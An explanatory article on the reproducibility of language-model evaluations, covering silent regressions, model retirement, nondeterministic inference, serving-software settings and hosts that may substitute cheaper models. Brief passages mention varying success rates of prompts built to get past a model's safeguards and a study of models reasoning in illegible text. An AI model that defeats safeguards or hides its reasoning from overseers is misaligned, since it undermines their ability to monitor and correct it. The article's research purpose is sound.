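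The February decline could have come from adaptive thinking, from the new model or from a change in the kind of work Vanik gave it. The further decline in March is hard to interpret because Vanik was also scaling up, running one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The early records also seem incomplete. The report lists 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 API requests, although a prompt normally produces at least one request.

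The evidence that reasoning is rationed according to server load is even weaker. Estimated reasoning was shortest around 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when servers may be busy, but it was longer during working hours than outside them. People may also give the model different work in the evening.

Separating these explanations would have required rerunning the same tasks with one setting changed. Cherny told users in a reply how to restore high effort and turn off adaptive thinking, so they could have tried this once they knew the settings mattered. The audit contains no such comparison.

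### Why the company needed weeks

Anthropic could inspect every component, yet the misrouting lasted from August 5 to September 4, 2025, before the first fix. The bug that deleted reasoning lasted 15 days, and engineers spent more than a week of that finding and confirming its cause. (The effort change lasted longer, but Anthropic had announced it inside the product and had only to decide whether to reverse it.)

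Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the problem in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults occurred, so they often lacked the failed runs even though they had the weights and the code.

In 2026, the tests did not cover the conditions that caused the problems. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which an automated test would rarely include. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one of them even in public builds. Several weeks of testing the length limit showed no sign of harm.

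Small losses are also hard to detect in noisy scores. Suppose a change lowers a pass rate from 80% to 77%. With 500 independent runs of each version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, nearly as large as the loss. An evaluator would need about 2,900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce this number, but teams that test dozens of small changes will still miss some losses of this size.

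Locating such a fault therefore requires both access to the components and a test that triggers it. Anthropic has since promised to test every system prompt change more broadly and to have more staff use the public build. It also gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

### OpenAI's search and a fault it missed

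OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex, in the fall of 2025, when users complained that it had become worse. One wrote in the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* that it was "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks". *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) describes an investigation that found no single large cause.

OpenAI did find several small causes. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Quality fell with each compaction of a long session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in how the software restricted token choice made the model switch languages mid-sentence. To narrow the search, OpenAI moved its staff to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off. It also began linking users' complaints to the exact hardware that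 had served them, which no outsider could have done.

The team tested every release of the Codex command-line program from version 0.40 on and found no loss of quality. But Fitch reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that version 0.43 had introduced a serious slowdown. A security measure removed settings that tell programs where to find certain software libraries. As a result, on some setups, mathematical programs that Codex launched switched to much slower methods without showing an error message. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7 seconds.

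John Zachary Fitch, an outside developer, traced this to a single change in the harness, whose code is public. Fitch established the cause without statistics, by printing the settings in an ordinary terminal and again inside Codex, where they were missing. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked Fitch for the investigation.

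The fault was in the open part of Codex, so the closed model did not matter here. Still, the faulty code had been public for more than three months before anyone explained the problem. OpenAI's tests probably missed it because they did not use the affected setups.

### Would an open model have fared better?

With an open-weight model in an open harness, any user can keep the weights fixed and change one component at a time. MiniMax, a Chinese company, measured the effect of a mistake much like Claude Code's deletion bug. Some harnesses were discarding the earlier reasoning of its open-weight model M2. MiniMax (2025) compared scores with and without that reasoning:

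| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The loss ranged from 2 points on the software benchmark to 23 on another, so a company that checked only the software benchmark could easily have dismissed it as noise. A later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the gains from keeping the reasoning as particularly large for software engineering, which does not fit these figures. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat the comparison. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes many of the complaints about M2's performance to discarding the reasoning.

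vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes another case, in which an outsider swapped components to find a fault. The investigator was trying to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. On the same test, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and the vLLM setup produced only 218. The investigator then formatted the conversation by hand, bypassing vLLM's usual formatting, and sent the text directly to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights had not caused them.

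The investigator read the formatted text and found that vLLM had left out the marker that starts the model's turn. The same method revealed two smaller faults, one in the handling of empty messages and one in the code that reads tool calls. After repairs, the setup made about 1,000 valid calls (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). A user of a closed API could not have inspected the formatted text, because the maker formats it on its own servers.

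However, the investigator needed help from Moonshot's engineers. They explained that the company's API corrects the names of earlier tool calls before the model receives them, and that another component prevents the model from calling tools the user has not offered. Moonshot's perfect score came from a system that included both of these as well as the downloaded weights. vLLM had neither, and more than 300 calls still failed.

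Moonshot AI later published tests to help users distinguish a weak model from a faulty installation. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* matches some tests to particular faults. For example, tests that require very long answers reveal memory errors or the effects of quantization. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Kimi K2 never worked properly on vLLM, so its problems were not a regression. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a closer parallel to Anthropic's server faults. According to OpenClawEco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a secondhand summary of the company's account, users of Zhipu's service reported garbled and repetitive output. Zhipu could not reproduce it under normal conditions and needed weeks to find the cause. When engineers simulated heavy traffic, the errors appeared in three to five of every 10,000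 requests. The servers were reusing memory before other operations had finished with it.

A user who had downloaded GLM-5 could have run the same prompts privately, seen no garbled text and reasonably suspected Zhipu's servers. But finding the memory fault required running the company's serving software under heavy load.

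## Can a result from a hosted closed model be repeated later?

To repeat a published test of a closed model, a later team sends the same prompts to the same model name and compares the scores. The comparison means little unless the name still refers to the same system, which only the maker can ensure.

### How a named model changes or disappears

The model behind a name can change. Google has offered aliases for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable model, so a test repeated a year later would reach a newer model without any error message. Using a dated snapshot prevents this, but only if the original paper gives the date. OpenAI released three snapshots of GPT-4o in 2024, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, so if a paper gives the model only as "GPT-4o", its results could come from any of them.

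A snapshot does not keep the filters, hidden prompts or servers around the model unchanged, and the maker can also remove a setting that the original test used. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests that set the temperature fail in the API version dated October 21, 2026, but earlier versions still accept the setting for models older than Claude Opus 4.7. Repeating a test of Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 therefore requires an earlier API version as well as the old model.

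Tests of chat apps are even harder to repeat, because users usually cannot tell which version they are using. But companies can object to tests run through the API for a different reason. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that chatbots were spreading misinformation, Google replied that the study had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel". Google said it had retested the same claims on the Gemini website, where they were "consistently debunked". Both results may be correct, since they come from different systems, but outsiders cannot repeat Google's test on the same version of the website.

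Finally, the maker can retire the model. Requests then fail, so at least nobody mistakes a new model for the old one.

### How long a model stays available

The table gives the companies' current rules, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's *Model versions*.

| Company | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialized variants, and possibly only two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on June 11, 2026, shutdown on December 11 |
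| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on September 30, 2026, retired on November 30 |
| Google | Lists a retirement date, or a date before which it will not retire the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: released on June 17, 2025, available until at least October 16, 2026 |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of what it currently promises for generally available models. When it retires a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers, including researchers, have fine-tuned.

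Some models remain available after their developer retires them from general use. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they host. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again someday.

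These lifetimes are short compared with the time it takes to publish a paper. Anthropic typically commits to keeping a new model available for one year. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was already 474 days old when the paper appeared online. For papers published in 2026, the median was 531 days. Readers may therefore be unable to repeat a typical result even on the day it is published.

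### The retirement of Codex

Researchers got much less warning in March 2023, when OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex, its model for writing code, that Thursday. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a blog post from that week, counted 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. The post calls this a likely undercount because it leaves out papers published elsewhere and those still in progress, but some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without using it.

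After the criticism, OpenAI said it would let researchers apply for continued access for a limited time. It advised other users to switch to GPT-3.5. If someone checks a published Codex result with a substitute model and gets a different result, the two models may differ or the original paper may be wrong, and without Codex there is no way to tell which.

The same problem affects studies that use a closed model to grade answers. Blankvoort (*The benefits of open-source AI*, 2026) warns that such studies depend on every closed model among the graders. For example, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (*What Proves You Wrong*, 2026) tested how well four models propose research ideas, using a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. They require a complete rerun if anyone replaces the judge. A second judge from another company agreed with the first on 86.1% of the clear-cut comparisons and ranked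 the four models in the same order. Another judge could therefore reproduce the ranking after Gemini's retirement, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a model can change under the same name. OpenAI's API at the time offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers could give both versions of each model the same tasks. The most quoted task was to decide whether a number is prime, using a prompt that told the model to think step by step.

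In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test could not show this. If every number tested is prime, the score is how often the model answers "yes". A model that always answers "yes" gets 100% and one that always answers "no" gets 0%, though neither can tell a prime from a composite (a number with factors other than 1 and itself).

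Narayanan and Kapoor then tested 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the direction of the guess had changed.

They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in its long initial training, from its behavior, which companies frequently adjust with cheaper fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may still have an ability that a particular prompt no longer elicits.

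Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites to their own test. They also added a task in which the model counts the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

| Model and task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4, 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
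| GPT-3.5, 500 primes and 500 composites | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4, counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, counting happy numbers | 30.6% | 48.2% |

The March version of GPT-4 scored 84.0%, so it was not just answering "prime" every time, which would have scored 50%. The conflict with the reply probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. A model that tried a few small divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would do very well on the random composites and fail on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

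The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its 51.1% accuracy looks like guessing. It had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer was 4 characters long, compared with 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the drop could have come from the model no longer writing out its work.

The fall on the happy-number task is harder to dismiss because the answer is a count, so a new preference for "no" cannot explain it. But GPT-4's answers shrank on this task too, from about 2,160 characters to 10. Showing that the June version had lost the ability would have required trying other ways to get it to work through the steps and finding that they also failed.

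The distinction makes little difference to anyone repeating a result. A study that used "GPT-4" in March and a rerun in June could have produced scores more than 30 points apart, even if both teams used the same prompts and made no mistakes.

### Fable 5 before and after its suspension

Changing a filter can have a similar effect. Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, after the US government's restrictions, with the same name but a new classifier for cybersecurity requests. The classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8.

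Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two versions on Mercor's own benchmarks. The overall score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, with almost all of the drop in one of the test's two parts.

| Test | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE, observability (debugging from the data that running software produces) | 69.7% | 50.3% |
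| APEX-Agents (professional services) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor writes that the new version "seems to struggle with diagnosis". But the filter may instead have flagged more of the debugging tasks, which Opus 4.8 then did. The scores for the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself would help distinguish between these explanations.

The debugging score on BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, fell much further, from 86.2 to 25.9. Only 3 of the 12 tasks reached Fable 5. Three perfect scores and nine zeros would average 25, so the new score almost entirely reflects how many tasks the filter intercepted. Someone who knew only the model's name and the two scores would conclude that Fable 5 had nearly lost the ability to debug.

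A count of diverted tasks, such as the one Vals AI published for Fable 5.1, prevents this mistake. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% on SRE Bench with fallbacks, but a fallback model took part in 195 of the 262 tasks. On the 67 tasks it did alone, it succeeded 28 times, or 42%. If Anthropic changes the filter again, a later team can still compare its results on the same 67 tasks with the 42%.

### Attempts to repeat published results

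In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce published experiments. They collected 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Sixty-nine of the papers used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but the researchers could run only five of the 18.

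They reran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the cost reached about $500. They counted a published number as reproduced if it fell within the range that contained 95% of the rerun results. None of the studies was fully reproduced.

| Task in the original study | Outcome of the reruns |
|---|---|
| Translating code into other languages | Far lower: from Python, 79.9% success originally and 46% to 55% in the reruns |
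| Summarizing code | No published result within range |
| Writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 5 of 26 results within range |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | About two-thirds of results within range |
| Parsing log files | 25 of 32 results within range |

Missing or incomplete material was a bigger obstacle than closed models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had incomplete material that nobody could repair. Open weights would not have helped with either problem. Retired models caused trouble in five of the 18 more promising papers. Angermeir and colleagues describe retirement as the only obstacle they found that is specific to commercial models.

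The three outright failures are also hard to interpret. The translation study had used GPT-4 without naming a snapshot, so the team chose one from June 2023. The gap of about 30 points could come from a different snapshot, a different software setup or a mistake in the original. Most of the code-summary study had used a version of Codex that no longer existed, and the rest had used GPT-3.5 Turbo without specifying a snapshot. In several cases the team may have tested a different system from the original, so a mismatch does not show that the published result was wrong.

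Some of the successes are also weak. In the study of security flaws, one setup's precision (how often its warnings were right) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 identical runs. The published 75.2% is within that range, but so are many numbers that would support different conclusions.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many papers in medicine face this problem. It found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers, of which 77.7% were of commercial models with retirement schedules. In 42% of all mentions, the maker had already retired the model when the paper came out or planned to do so within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

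The 42% is probably too low now. When Wolfrath and colleagues did their count, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no retirement date, and together they account for about 1,400 mentions. OpenAI will shut both down on January 14, 2027. Depending on when those papers came out, the share could be as high as 58%. The count also leaves out abstracts that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and the results in those papers are even harder to repeat.

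### Do old findings hold for new models?

When the original model is no longer available, researchers can still test whether a finding holds for its successors. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings. For each finding, they ran the same setup on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the results.

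Each effect is measured relative to the original, so 1 means it is as strong as in the paper and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counts as expired if the trend puts its effect at 0.2 or less by the end of September 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had become stronger.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a reference. Most of the findings that no longer hold describe failures of ability, such as inventing references, miscounting letters or missing facts in the middle of a long text. Findings about preferences have lasted better. For example, models that judge other models' work now favor their own answers even more strongly than in the original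 study.

The 44% may not apply to language model research in general, because widely cited findings often describe striking failures that developers have an obvious reason to fix. A finding can also count as expired while the effect remains strong in some models, because the rule uses the overall trend.

A finding that no longer holds for newer models may still have been correct for the original one. GPT-3.5 may well have invented 55% of its references, and later models may be better. But an effect could also shrink in a retest because the original study exaggerated it, perhaps through a small sample or an unusual prompt. Rerunning the test on the original model would help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders usually cannot do that once the maker of a closed model has retired it.

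Much of the confusion comes from how papers word their claims. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes an April 2026 paper that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The result may be sound for GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence about the models students were using when the paper came out.

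### What authors can preserve

Authors can prevent some of this by describing exactly what they tested. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the full version name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", just as clinical studies must report drug lot numbers. The test date matters too, because the system around a model snapshot can change. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) also recommends noting what has changed by the time a journal accepts the paper, and publishing later updates as additions, without changing the original text.

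Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance. In the study of security flaws, the original researchers ran their experiments only twice, not enough to reveal a range as wide as 50% to 82%. Without knowing that range, a later team that gets 60% cannot tell whether the model has changed.

The notice period before a model is retired is often the last chance to run it alongside its replacement. OpenAI advises its customers to do this before switching, and researchers can do the same to connect old results with new ones. If both models get similar scores on the same questions, later work with the new model is easier to compare with the original work. If the scores differ, researchers at least know by how much.

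Authors should also save every raw response, not just the scores. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 named models between May 30 and June 11, 2026, and ten were gone by August 17. Several of its analyses could still be repeated because 293 raw outputs had been kept. With only summary tables, the paper says, "half this paper would be unfalsifiable". Authors should also keep the prompts in their own storage. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for reusable prompts stored on its platform.

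An archive lets other people check the grading, recalculate the scores and look for patterns that the authors missed. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and responses, and Narayanan and Kapoor used them to show that GPT-4 had listed possible divisors without dividing by them. But the archive from the first version of the study contained only answers about primes. To find out how the models treated composite numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor had to ask 500 new questions, which they could do only because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. An archive also can't prove that the named model produced its answers, or show how often the same prompt would have led to a different one.

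## Do downloadable weights make results repeatable?

Once an evaluator has downloaded a model's weights, the maker can no longer change or withdraw that copy. The maker of a hosted closed model can do both, which is the main obstacle to repeating a test of one. Even with identical weights, though, two teams can get different answers and scores, because an answer depends on more than the weights.

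### What the weights leave open

The weights and architecture fix the function that the model computes. Whoever runs the model chooses the rest.

| Choice | How it can change a result |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Lower precision rounds the weights and intermediate results more coarsely |
| Hardware | Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order |
| Serving software | Some programs add tokens or settings of their own |
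| Chat template | It turns a conversation into the text the model reads, and one missing marker spoiled most of Kimi K2's tool calls in vLLM |
| Decoding | It determines which token the system picks |
| Scoring code | It decides whether "It opened in 1962" counts as "1962" |

### Why the same request can give different text

Even on a single server, the same request often produces different text at temperature zero. That setting should make the output repeatable, because the system always takes the most probable token.

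Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still affect the last ones. A language model adds long lists of numbers to compute each probability, so adding them in a different order can change the probability slightly.

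*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, disputes the common assumption that the order varies mainly because a chip's many cores finish their work at unpredictable times. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical.

Its explanation is that servers handle several users' requests together in a batch. The kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, split a long sum differently depending on the batch size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' requests can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers for a given request.

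The resulting differences are tiny and affect the text only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, then 46.64% and 46.65% in another run of the same question. The first answer therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have". Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two texts can differ completely from then on.

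Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

### When different text means a different score

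Differences in wording matter to an evaluator only if they change the score. To test whether scores change, Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points.

| Number format | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
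|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits, coarser rounding) | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0.12 |

AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than three percentage points. The model's twelve scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, so they spanned at least 17 points. A team that ran the test once could have reported a score at either end of that range. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's scores varied by only about one point.

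The model also writes out long reasoning before it answers, so there are many points at which a small difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. The AIME scores of the two models in the study that do not reason this way varied by less than two points.

Calculating in 32 bits almost eliminated the variation. It normally takes twice the memory, but Yuan and colleagues developed a method that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for the calculations. For evaluators who can run a test many times, they recommend sampling at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with its error.

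Exact repetition is more valuable in counterfactual re-runs, where it saves the evaluator from needing many runs to separate an edit's effect from chance.

### The remedy and who can use it

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

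LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source serving program SGLang added the method within weeks, with an average slowdown of about 34%. In one of LMSYS's tests, the ordinary version gave 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the new one gave the same output every time. LMSYS recommends the slower mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

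Making answers repeatable can reduce output more on busy commercial servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut a server's total output by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower kernels too. *CoRun* (2026) measured batch-invariant matrix multiplication at up to 36 times slower than the standard kind. That is a worst case, and Thinking Machines Lab had lost only about 20% of its speed on this operation. *CoRun* proposes keeping the fast kernels and padding the batches to the same shape, so that the order of addition does not change.

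Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same type of chip running the same software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the guarantee to different types of GPU by restricting each GPU to a standard operation that rounds the same way on all of them.

All of these methods require control of the serving software. In SGLang, whoever starts the server turns on the repeatable mode. Customers of a closed API cannot do this, and neither can people who rent an open-weight model, unless the hosting company offers it.

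### Hidden settings in the serving software

The choice of serving program can change a model's score even when requests are not batched. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models in six programs on the same chip, one request at a time. They set the temperature to zero and kept the weights, precision and prompts the same. They tested each model on four benchmarks. Across the 20 pairs of model and benchmark, the gap between the best and worst program ranged from 0.09 to 16.6 points, with a median of about 3.3.

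The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% in Hugging Face's Transformers, which served as the reference, and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Two hidden settings in Ollama explain most of this:

- Ollama put an extra start-of-text token before the prompt, although the researchers had told it to leave the prompt alone. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points.
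- Ollama also penalized the model for repeating itself. Turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points, perhaps because a worked solution has to repeat the same numbers.

Another program, LMDeploy, had added the same kind of token and scored 73.5%. Removing the token raised the score to 78.2%, in line with the remaining programs.

Once the settings matched, the remaining differences came from rounding and had no consistent direction. For example, most of the programs save time by reusing calculations from the beginning of a prompt. Turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 in another program. The test has 198 questions, so those changes amount to seven questions and one question.

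Despite differences of this size, the models ranked in the same order as in the reference program in 19 of 20 cases, because most of their scores were far apart. The exception involved two models whose GPQA scores were less than three points apart. Safety results can also vary between programs. The success rate of prompts designed to get around one model's safeguards varied by 8.9 points.

Pape and colleagues found the hidden settings because they could control the exact tokens that reached the model and change one setting at a time. Readers of a paper often cannot tell which serving program the researchers used. Of 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models locally, 2,257 linked to no code, and only 36% of those named the serving program. Among the papers with code on GitHub, 63% included a file describing the software environment.

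### The test itself can differ

Two teams may run different versions of a benchmark under the same name. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes reproducible evaluation as a problem. Newer comparisons suggest that the evaluation code now matters more for agents than for simple question-and-answer tests.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four widely used programs for running the GPQA Diamond benchmark. They use the same multiple-choice questions, but the instructions are worded differently in each, and the default temperature is 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. But scores varied about as much between repeated runs with the same settings,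 so this test shows no clear effect of the prompt. With 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of about three points.

The harness makes a bigger difference for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, even though Kimi's weights are downloadable.

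Grading adds another source of variation. Programs that grade GPQA search the model's text for the chosen letter and can miss an answer in an unexpected format. Other benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers or play a customer, and the choice of that model can noticeably change the score.

### One model on many hosts

Most of these problems come together when evaluators rent an open-weight model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in late 2025. They found that hosts of the same model differ in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they report errors. (The researchers work at a company, QingCheng.AI, and did not measure the quality of the answers.)

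Epoch AI did measure it, running several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some of the causes had little to do with the model's abilities:

- Some hosts returned empty answers or cut them off early.
- Some had lower length limits than they advertised.
- Some rejected requests because of heavy traffic, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers for this comparison.
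- Amazon's service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the older Qwen3. This is awkward for evaluators, who want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

Artificial Analysis runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and AIME 32 times on each host to distinguish differences between hosts from chance variation. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, highlighted its surprising early results for gpt-oss-120b. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that the model scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA on Amazon Bedrock than on the best host. Durner adds that later measurements were higher, so at least part of the gap was fixable.

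Many researchers reach these hosts through OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosting companies. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used it to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology. They classified each sentence 100 times at temperature zero, with eight open-weight models and 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time.

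For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within individual hosts, so staying with one host would not have solved the problem. When Higton and colleagues ran the task on their own hardware, each sentence got the same label in every run.

Matthew points out in *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your ...* that a larger sample doesn't necessarily help either, because OpenRouter does not assign hosts purely at random. If a researcher tests the original model on Monday while a good host is down, then tests a change on Tuesday when that host is back, the change will seem to have helped.

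Matthew also describes a case in which poor hosting apparently undermined a published result. A 2025 paper by Arun Jose reported that models sometimes reason in illegible text. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the work in April 2026 and found that legibility and ability depended heavily on the host, even among hosts that seemed to use the same precision. Jose conceded that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper did not properly support some of its conclusions. Because the model was open-weight, nostalgebraist could run it on several hosts and find the problem.

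### Is the host serving the model it names?

Hosts may also answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state this as a statistical test. Let P_host(y | x) be the probability that the host returns text y to prompt x, and P_named(y | x) the probability that the named model would write it:

No substitution: P_host(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every prompt x

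Substitution: the two differ for at least some prompts

An auditor has to work out which model a host is running from only a sample of its answers. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because a hidden instruction can make it give a false one. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copies. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers can distinguish unrelated models with about 98% accuracy.

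A dishonest host can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognize questions from well-known benchmarks and send those to the real model. Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities are stronger evidence of which model answered than text is, but many hosts do not provide them. Hardware that certifies which program it is running could offer better proof, if hosts agreed to install it.

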